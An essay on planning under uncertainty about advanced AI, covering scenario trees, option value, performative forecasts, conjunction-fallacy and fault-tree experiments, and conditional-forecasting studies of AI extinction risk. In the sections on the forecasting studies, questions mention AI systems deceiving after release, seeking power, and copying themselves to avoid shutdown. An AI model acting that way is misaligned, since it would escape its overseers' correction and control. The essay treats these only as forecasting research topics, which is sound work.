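A table of plans doesn't show the order of events. Stochastic programming, an area of operations research used in energy and finance, deals with sequences of decisions made while people are still learning what will happen. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Multistage Stochastic Programming*, set out such problems on scenario trees and add a constraint called nonanticipativity, which means a decision can't depend on information the planner doesn't have yet. If two paths are identical up to the moment of decision, the planner has to do the same thing on both. In the example tree, a laboratory that sets its budget before governments decide on an agreement must use the same budget for all six leaves. It can choose different budgets only after it can tell the paths apart.

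A planner therefore cannot write the best plan for each scenario and then carry out whichever turns out to be right. A numerical example by Defourny and colleagues shows what can go wrong. A quantity starts at zero and moves up or down by one, with equal probability, three times. The planner begins with one unit of resources, which is worth 1 if left unspent. The planner can spend it on flexibility, which reduces its value to 0.8 but allows an adjustment after the first move and another after the second. At the end, the planner loses 0.4 times the square of the gap between the quantity and the combined adjustments.

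The eight equally likely paths average out to a flat line at zero, but the quantity never follows that line because its first move always takes it away from zero. A planner who treated the average as the forecast would see no need for flexibility, leave the unit unspent and expect a result of 1. The actual expected result is −0.2, because the squared gap averages 3 when the planner can't adjust. The best first step is to spend the whole unit on flexibility. This lowers the result by 0.2 at the start but cuts the expected loss from 1.2 to 0.45, for an expected result of 0.35.

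Defourny and colleagues also work out the best first step for each of the eight paths separately, as if the planner knew which was coming. The same step is best for six of the paths, but taking it yields only 0.2167. Averaging the eight first steps yields 0.2431. None of the eight individual plans begins with the step that is best overall, because a planner who knows the future has less use for flexibility. Someone who draws up the ideal strategy for each future in a scenario set and then looks for what most of the strategies have in common can miss the best first step in the same way.

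A mainline scenario is usually one plausible path rather than an average, but planning for it alone has the same drawback as planning for an average. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quote a reviewer's similar criticism that studies of pollution damage had treated a probabilistic phenomenon as if it were certain.

### Hedging and waiting

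People often hedge by dividing their resources between plans. Suppose a planner can mix Plans F and N in any proportion, and the result is the weighted average of the two plans' results. An equal split has an expected value of 37%, halfway between the two plans and worse than putting everything into N. Under minimax regret, however, the planner would put two thirds into F and one third into N. This gives 80% with an agreement and 25% without, and reduces the largest regret to 10 points.

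Hedging improves the expected value only if a mixed plan does better than this proportional blend. That can happen when the first money spent on each plan achieves the most, or when some early investment is useful on both branches. A mixed plan that gave 80% with an agreement and 33% without would have an expected value of 42.4%, higher than that of either pure plan, although it would not be the best plan in either situation.

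Another possibility is to wait. If the planner could choose between F and N after governments had decided, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.35, or 46%, compared with 40% for committing to N now. Waiting is therefore worth up to six points. If the delay itself lowered both plans' success rates by more than six points, the planner should commit to N at once. (The same six points are what a planner who must choose now would gain from a perfect forecast of the agreement.)

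Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher helped to introduce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment. It exists only if a decision is uncertain and hard to reverse and the planner can learn something by delaying. In the chapter's example, a government must decide whether to preserve a forest or turn it into farmland. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and converting it later is worth 140. Waiting is better than committing to permanent preservation only if the forest lacks valuable information, because the government can then convert it and get 140 instead of 60.

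This makes waiting sound safer than it often is. The OECD chapter points out that postponing action on global warming involves two kinds of irreversibility, because money spent on action can't be recovered and warming that happens during the delay can't be undone. AI planners who wait for governments have a similar problem, because some alignment research may take years and the time lost can't be recovered. Option value is also not always large. The chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

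### Plans that change the odds

So far we have assumed that the chance of an agreement is 20% whatever the planner does. Defourny and colleagues note that stochastic programming often makes this assumption, which is reasonable for the weather or interest rates. It is less reasonable for a large AI company choosing between Plans F and N, since governments may notice the choice. The company should therefore evaluate each plan using the probability of an agreement if it adopts that plan.

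If preparing for an agreement makes one more likely, Plan F can be the better choice even when the initial chance of an agreement is lower. It beats N's 40% if adopting it would raise that chance from 20% to above about 29%. This is below the one-third threshold because F's result now includes the benefit of making an agreement more likely. Preparing for failure could also make failure more likely, but with these numbers that would not change the decision. Even if choosing N eliminated any chance of an agreement, N would still give 35%, one percentage point more than F gives if the chance stays at 20%.

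Such effects are hard to estimate. Defourny and colleagues observe that a planner can learn about an independent process by watching it, but needs data on what follows from each decision to learn about a process that responds to decisions. Nobody has this data for treaties on advanced AI. Planners are strongly tempted to assume a convenient effect, and one who wants to justify working on the favourable branch can always claim that the work makes that branch more likely.

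### Forecasts that change the odds

A published forecast can have the same effect as a plan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Some forecasts help bring about what they predict, as when a website recommends a video because its system predicts that a visitor will like it. Others make themselves wrong, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app shows it as clear.

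In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the probability of the event, as long as small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in that probability. If the published probability is plotted on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, the graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal at some point, where the published and resulting probabilities are equal.

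*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers two simple models of these effects. In the first, the true probability moves towards the forecast. If the forecast has a weight of 0.3, publishing 50% raises the chance of an agreement from 20% to 29% (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.20), which is still well below the forecast. Only a forecast of 20% would match the resulting probability.

In the second model, a confident forecast pushes the true probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The weight on 50% is 4(f − 0.5)², where f is the forecast, so it is zero when the forecast is 50% and one when it is 0% or 100%. Publishing the original 20% would raise the chance of an agreement to 30.8%, perhaps because alarmed diplomats would try harder. To be right after publication, a forecaster would have to publish 26.6%.

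The guarantee fails if people respond suddenly. Suppose that governments make a serious effort whenever the published chance of an agreement is below 50%, which raises it to 70%, but relax at any higher forecast, which lowers it to 20%. Every possible forecast is then wrong. There can also be several correct forecasts. If each government will sign only if it expects the others to, a forecast of 10% and a forecast of 70% might both come true, and accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one to the other. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that forecasters can always achieve calibrated predictions of events they influence, but that such predictions are not always desirable. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

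These effects make published AI scenarios harder to judge. If an author describes a catastrophe, governments are alarmed and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. But an author who was simply wrong can claim the same. Authors can reduce the ambiguity by saying in advance whether their probabilities allow for the reaction to their own work, and what reaction they expect.

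## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

A published scenario can change its readers' beliefs as well as their actions, even when it contains no new evidence. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, usually by giving two groups different descriptions of the same event. For example, one group might read only the event, while the other reads a story that leads up to it. By the product rule, a story can't be more probable than its own ending, so if people rate the story higher, researchers can tell there is an error in the judgements without knowing the true probability.

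### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiment, a study of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the answers, which limits the effect of a few high figures, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

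The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They estimated the probability of a 30% drop in American consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a similar study of 245 Canadian students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

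Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. This makes the experiment more like ordinary reading, since the reader of a detailed scenario rarely sees the same ending without the events leading up to it. It also answers the objection that people took "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists, points out that people who saw only the suspension had no reason to read it that way.

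A story can't be more probable than its ending, so at least one group's estimate was wrong, but we can't tell from the figures which. Perhaps the story made the second group too confident. Or perhaps the first group's estimate was too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion, in which case the second group learned something from the scenario and were right to think a suspension more likely than they otherwise would have. Tversky and Kahneman allow for errors in both directions.

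In other experiments people saw both statements and still judged the longer one more probable. In the most famous, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of these students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They attribute it to representativeness, meaning that people judge how well each statement fits their picture of Linda and report that judgement as a probability.

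Expertise in the subject did little to prevent the error. In one experiment, 103 hospital doctors ranked the possible symptoms of patients, including a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one (such as partial paralysis with shortness of breath) above the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked afterwards said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too. Offering a prize did not help much either. When 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of dice rolls, 65% preferred a sequence of six results to a sequence of five that it contained.

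Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, 85% committed the conjunction fallacy when the two statements about Linda were part of a list of eight. Among 64 graduate students with some training in statistics who rated the two statements in a more direct test, 36% did. These rates are poor evidence of how common the error is in daily life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it.

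### What makes a story persuasive

Much of a story's effect on judgement comes from the causal links between its events. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the second half of the statement was about the age of an unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the same error. Each fact was as probable as before, but the age no longer seemed to explain the heart attack.

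A motive can have the same effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee, with no motive given. Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an action if it explains the action reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind immediately. They suspect that the oil question produced a smaller effect than the Polish one because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of rising prices.

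This suggests that an AI scenario will most increase how likely a reader thinks its ending is when it describes a plausible mechanism the reader had not considered. Such a scenario may also be the most informative, so the reader has to separate what they learned about the mechanism from the persuasive effect of the story. Asking how likely the ending was by other routes helps with this.

Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimates of the second. A scenario tree guards against this because its author has to give the cause a separate probability.

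On planning, they argue that judging by scenarios makes people favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the successful execution of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Each step on the single path to success looks reasonable, but anyone writing a story of failure has to pick one of many possible breakdowns, and whichever they pick will look far-fetched. Critics who describe a single way a favourable branch could fail are therefore at a disadvantage, even when failure is more probable overall.

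Detail can still be worth including. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

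### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a causal story. Earlier studies had found that people thought a hypothetical event more likely after explaining it, and researchers had attributed this to the causal connections people made while explaining. Carroll suspected that the event had become easier to imagine. Judging an event likely because it is easy to imagine is called the simulation heuristic, and Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tried to separate its effect from that of causal explanation. In one of the paper's two experiments, which had 97 participants, undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one, and the same was true for Ford.

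In 1982, Gregory and colleagues extended the finding to personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, so imagining an event affected behaviour as well as beliefs. Someone writing a mainline scenario may spend months imagining one course of events, which is a much longer version of the same exercise.

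Studies of known risks show how large such errors can be. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. People overestimated dramatic causes of death such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Their errors closely matched the coverage in two newspapers. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, since public opinion also influences what newspapers print.

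They conclude that discussing an improbable hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers in that field told the public about a remote risk that new organisms might escape, and quickly regretted it when the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. The researchers may still have been right to speak, because an improbable hazard can deserve public discussion.

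### Splitting a branch into pieces

Readers who are shown several scenarios, to avoid the bias a single vivid one can cause, may give all of them too much probability if each is easy to imagine. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this in scenario exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When the exercises split possible futures into more specific branches, experts' probabilities for those branches added up to more than 100%.

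In an invented example, a forecaster gives an international agreement on AI a 20% chance and no agreement 80%. Somebody then asks separately about an agreement that follows an accident, one that the United States and China negotiate in secret, and one that grows out of a trade deal. Each sounds plausible, so the forecaster gives each 10%. The three kinds of agreement now total 30%, which brings the whole tree to 110%. The chance of an agreement has risen only because the forecaster considered three kinds separately, without any new information about governments.

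The same effect appears in fault trees like those the reactor analysts used. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied the structure of a tree for the event "a car fails to start", and people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Dividing an outcome more finely than the alternatives can therefore make it look more likely, even if the tree's author doesn't claim that it is. An author who fears catastrophe has good reason to distinguish five kinds of catastrophe and may draw only one good ending. That tree will probably leave readers more worried than a tree with one bad ending and five good ones.

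Making the numbers add up to 100% removes the contradiction, but it doesn't ensure that each branch gets an appropriate probability. If the forecaster in the invented example scaled every figure down by the same factor, an agreement would have a 27% chance, still above the original 20%.

### Branches that nobody drew

Fischhoff and colleagues also removed branches from the tree. One group of students saw six main causes of starting failure, such as a flat battery, and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delays each category caused, and the answers had to add up to 100. Anyone who noticed that causes were missing would have added their share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the average answers, shown here as percentages.

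| Category | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

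The students who saw the first pruned tree should have raised "all other problems" from 7.8% to 46.8%, but they less than doubled it. They gave most of the removed causes' probability to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The researchers then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%, when the correct figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the experts as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on these averages the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students about 16%. With so few mechanics, the difference may be partly luck. Still, mechanics ought to have moved more than 41% when the tree left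 out the ignition system and the starter motor.

A second study reproduced the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, from all causes together, than people who saw the full tree. This may be the more serious problem for AI scenarios, because an author who overlooks a route to catastrophe can mislead readers about how likely catastrophe is as well as about its causes. A planner who overlooks ways things might turn out well could overestimate the likelihood of catastrophe.

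Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, test three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may be unable to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure where a cause belongs, such as whether a corroded cable counts as a battery problem (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). Russo and Kolzow separated these explanations by varying how credible the cover story was and by asking people, as a separate task, to think of causes. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If the problem is availability, a planner could list possible events before looking at anyone else's tree. If it is ambiguity, clearer definitions would help. If it is misplaced trust, the tree's author could state what they left out and why.

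Every pruned tree in these studies had an "all other problems" category, so adding one to a scenario tree is not enough. The planner also has to ask what might be in it. Slovic and colleagues list some things that experts have overlooked, and several have obvious counterparts in AI. People may react to a safety measure in ways that undo it, as when dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, which raises the average yearly loss. Safeguards may share a weakness, as at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Designers may also fail to see how a system works as a whole. The example tree also has omissions that a reader may well not have noticed, such as a branch in which governments go to war over AI.

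### Counting cases instead of judging chances

Rewording the question works well as a remedy for the conjunction fallacy in some problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students with no statistical training to estimate how many men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and how many were over 55 and had also had one. They worded the questions differently for different groups.

| Wording | Students | Gave the combination the higher figure |
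|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number of men out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

When people think of 100 individual men, they can more easily see that those who satisfy both conditions are among those who satisfy one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later built a broader criticism on such results. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer argued that stating problems in frequencies could make many supposed biases disappear, including overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. On this view, the errors come largely from the way psychologists ask their questions. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme, but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings.

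The older experiments support that verdict. Asking for frequencies helps people notice that one group contains another, but only if they are thinking about both groups. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and others how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Both questions asked for frequencies, and every word in the first group is also in the second, yet the median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Participants in the fault-tree study also estimated cases out of 100, and they still overlooked the missing branches.

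Asking for frequencies does not guarantee accurate estimates either. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack would die, and their average answer was 13,011. Another group estimated how many people survived a heart attack for each one who died, and their answers were equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. The two groups' answers differed by a factor of about 100, even though both questions asked for counts of people.

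Counting is still an easy way to improve a scenario tree. Of 1,000 invented worlds that follow the example tree, 360 turn out well, and an agreement holds in only 96 of those. A reader who had only a vivid story about one of the 96 would not be reminded of the other 264. However, the counts don't show that the original 20% was right or that the tree has all its branches.

### Training forecasters

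Another approach is to train the forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events, and the organizers scored them by how close those probabilities were to what happened. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, one in developing scenarios and another in probabilistic reasoning. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year. He considers it a rare exception, since there is generally little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

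The scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions, identify what might drive events and consider the best and worst cases. Unlike storytelling, it also taught them to make their probabilities coherent, so that all the options added up to 100%. People who apply such a rule would notice the contradiction in Tetlock's exercises. The tournaments mostly dealt with geopolitical and economic questions, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, and forecasters could find out fairly soon whether they had been right. Someone forecasting advanced AI over several decades gets much less feedback, so the benefit may not carry over.

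Even a forecaster who starts with a good tree has to revise it as events rule out some branches. Tetlock tested how well experts do this by comparing their revisions with what their own earlier probabilities implied. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs changed them in the wrong direction. Experts of both kinds made excuses for failed predictions. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists several in its summary of Tetlock's book, including bad timing, bad luck and the claim that the prediction had almost come true.

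Part of the trouble was that, before the events, few experts considered without prompting how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the world were wrong. In a scenario tree, whether that view is right would be the first node, as with the easy and hard worlds. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory under which a treaty has a 90% chance, and gives the other 30% to a rival theory under which it has a 20% chance. The expert's forecast should be 69% (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20), not 90%. If no treaty follows, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to about 23%. An expert who had written down only the 90% would find it much easier to call the failure bad luck.

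## Asking experts for conditional forecasts

A scenario tree needs well-chosen branch points as well as probabilities. A forecaster could add a node for almost any event that might happen in the next decade, but learning whether most of these events happened would barely change anyone's forecast of the final outcome.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions whose answers would matter most. The study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tetlock is a co-author. The interviews and most of the forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, so the numbers reflect what people thought then.

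### From interviews to questions

The researchers held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, forecasters with an exceptional record on short-term questions. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that the population falls below 5,000 and AI is a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked what could happen by an early date, often 2030, that would raise this probability the most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that earlier events in their tree had happened. The interviewee chose one event, gave a revised probability of extinction if it happened, and did the same for two later dates. Despite the 10% rule, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely but duller ones.

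The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with detailed criteria for a yes or a no. One expert worried that AI would leave large numbers of people without control over their own lives. The finished question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze the assets of 1% of the population for a year, keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds. This process can lose some of the original meaning. Another expert imagined an AI system doing something deceptive after its release, and investigators finding that it was no mistake. The finished question also counts a public report by a leading laboratory that one of its own advanced systems was deceptive, which is a much easier condition to meet.

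Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute answering each question. The researchers used these answers, and the rankings of five colleagues who stood in for the experts, to draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts answered a random selection.

### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by their "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to change their mind. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, then

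value of information = P(c) × KL[P(U | c) ‖ P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c) ‖ P(U)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a revised probability q has moved from the original probability p:

KL[q ‖ p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A person who is already nearly certain can't learn much from any question. The researchers therefore divide the result by the most this person could learn, which is what they would gain from being told the answer to U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U, −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). The score is then the percentage of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the question would remove on average.

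For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. This person gave the event in the question about frozen assets and lost votes a 0.5% chance, and said that it would raise the probability of extinction to 10% if it happened.

| Step | Calculation (natural logarithms) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction if the event doesn't happen | (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) ÷ 0.995 | 0.0503% |
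| Change of mind if it happens | KL[10% ‖ 0.1%] | 0.3666 |
| Change of mind if it doesn't | KL[0.0503% ‖ 0.1%] | 0.00015 |
| Value of information | 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 | 0.00198 |
| Maximum | Entropy of 0.1% | 0.00791 |
| Score | 0.00198 ÷ 0.00791 | 25% |

This is a very high score for an event with a one in 200 chance. The score is so high because the event accounts for half of this person's estimate of extinction risk (0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, out of 0.1%). If the same person had given the event a 0.005% chance, and still said that it would raise the risk to 10%, the score would have been only 0.2%. The event would change the forecast just as much if it happened, but it almost certainly wouldn't happen, and learning that it hadn't would tell the forecaster almost nothing. An event with a 20% chance that doubled the risk would score 1.3%.

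Most scores in the study are far below 25%, and even the answer to a question that sounds decisive may remove little uncertainty. In the example tree, a good outcome is twice as likely with an agreement as without one, yet learning whether governments will reach an agreement would remove only 4.6% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning whether they will reach one that holds would remove 8.5%.

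McCaslin and colleagues' measure concerns only beliefs, whereas decision theorists normally use "value of information" for the improvement in a decision, such as the six points a planner gains by learning about the agreement before choosing between Plans F and N. A question can therefore score well on the measure and still be useless to a planner who would do the same thing whatever the answer.

### What the forecasters found informative

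The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = .025). Among later questions, theirs were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. First, the interviewers asked for informative questions, while people on these sites choose questions that interest them. Second, the researchers picked most of the 13 interview questions after seeing quick ratings, many of which came from the same eight superforecasters, but picked the platform questions mainly by popularity. They included two random interview questions from the bottom half of the ratings, and both scored below the best platform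 question. The study is therefore better evidence for interviewing experts and then filtering their questions than for interviews alone.

The table gives average answers to some of the questions. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: score | Experts: chance | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
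| AI systems shut many people out of voting, assets or travel by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI that seeks power by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| High AI spending and little attention to safety by 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
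| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

Individual answers had a large effect on these averages. Without the one superforecaster whose score was 25%, the 3.6% in the first row would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. They report that no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, and they offer the ratings as a demonstration of the method.

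The two groups seem to want different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters learned most from concrete harm, while the experts also cared about whether alignment had succeeded. Because nearly all the experts were highly concerned about extinction and all the superforecasters were sceptical, the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of starting with a different view of the risk. The researchers also found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, so the experts were not a representative sample.

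Forecasters also have trouble with very low probabilities. Many at first gave answers in which extinction together with the event was more likely than extinction alone, the conjunction error that Tversky and Kahneman found. The survey software checked for this and prompted people to revise. The check could make their answers coherent, but it could not make them accurate, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over several decades, with or without conditions.

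Seven of the superforecasters also filled in a full tree in early 2024, giving probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events. Their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its starting level if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. By then, the group's starting estimate had risen to 0.94%. Two people had raised theirs about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. Those two revisions explain about half a percentage point of the increase. The rest probably reflects the smaller group and the decision to average the scenario probabilities and the conditional risks separately before multiplying them.

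In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for questions that would bring them closer together. The eight superforecasters also took part. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute reasons that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. Several questions together might do more, but their effects can't simply be added up because nobody asked how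 the answers would be correlated.

### A map of exclusive worlds

A team at AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, approached the problem from the other end. Instead of looking for informative events, it divided the future into worlds that can't overlap. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an interactive tree in which users assign each world a probability and a chance of catastrophe. The total is

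P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

where A might be the set of worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Users can split A again by the same rule. The basic tree separates worlds where several AI systems cause most of the danger from worlds where a single one does. It then divides the single-AI worlds by whether the system has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if so, whether it expects the catastrophe.

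Herrington gives an example in which raising the chance of catastrophe in the several-AI worlds from 10% to 15% raises a user's total by 2.2 percentage points. That user must therefore give those worlds a probability of 44%. With invented figures for the other worlds, the sum could be

0.44 × 10% + 0.36 × 25% + 0.20 × 2% = 4.4% + 9.0% + 0.4% = 13.8%

and with 15% in the first term it would be 16.0%. The website calculates this kind of sensitivity for every number a user enters. It also compares two people's trees and works out how much closer their totals would be if one accepted the other's figure at a given node.

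Because every split is between A and not A, the tree can't leave out a path, as Carlsmith's list of premises could. Drawing it also helped the team notice a possibility it had mostly overlooked, that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI might cause a catastrophe by mistake. But readers objected that the questions about what the AI knows and expects made no difference to their estimates, and that the tree didn't ask about things that did, such as whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will sign a treaty. A reply on the team's behalf defended the question about internal models on the grounds that "AI" also covers simple systems such as automated missile detectors.

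A node can also be uninformative because everyone already agrees about it. *are we locked into p doom*, an essay by a member of the project, describes another version of the tree with nodes for "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". Both were arguably certain already, which made their probabilities "all but meaningless". McCaslin and colleagues' measure would give such nodes a score near zero. People can also eventually check the answers to McCaslin and colleagues' questions, but nobody will be able to check whether we lived in a world where AI made catastrophe more likely. Herrington acknowledges that the team had trouble defining the node for that question.

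### Conditional forecasts and causes

A planner can't treat either project's conditional probabilities as estimates of what would happen if somebody intervened. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees could be causal but did not have to be, and the interviewers did not ask about causation. Good outcomes might follow an AI agreement because the agreement makes the world safer, or because governments are more likely to sign one when the world is already safer.

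The second explanation can produce exactly the numbers in the example tree. Suppose governments are cautious in 35 of 100 invented worlds and reckless in the other 65, and that alignment depends only on whether they are cautious or reckless.

| | Worlds with an agreement | Worlds without one | Chance that alignment succeeds, with or without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious governments | 15 | 20 | 75% |
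| Reckless governments | 5 | 60 | 15% |
| Expected successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | |

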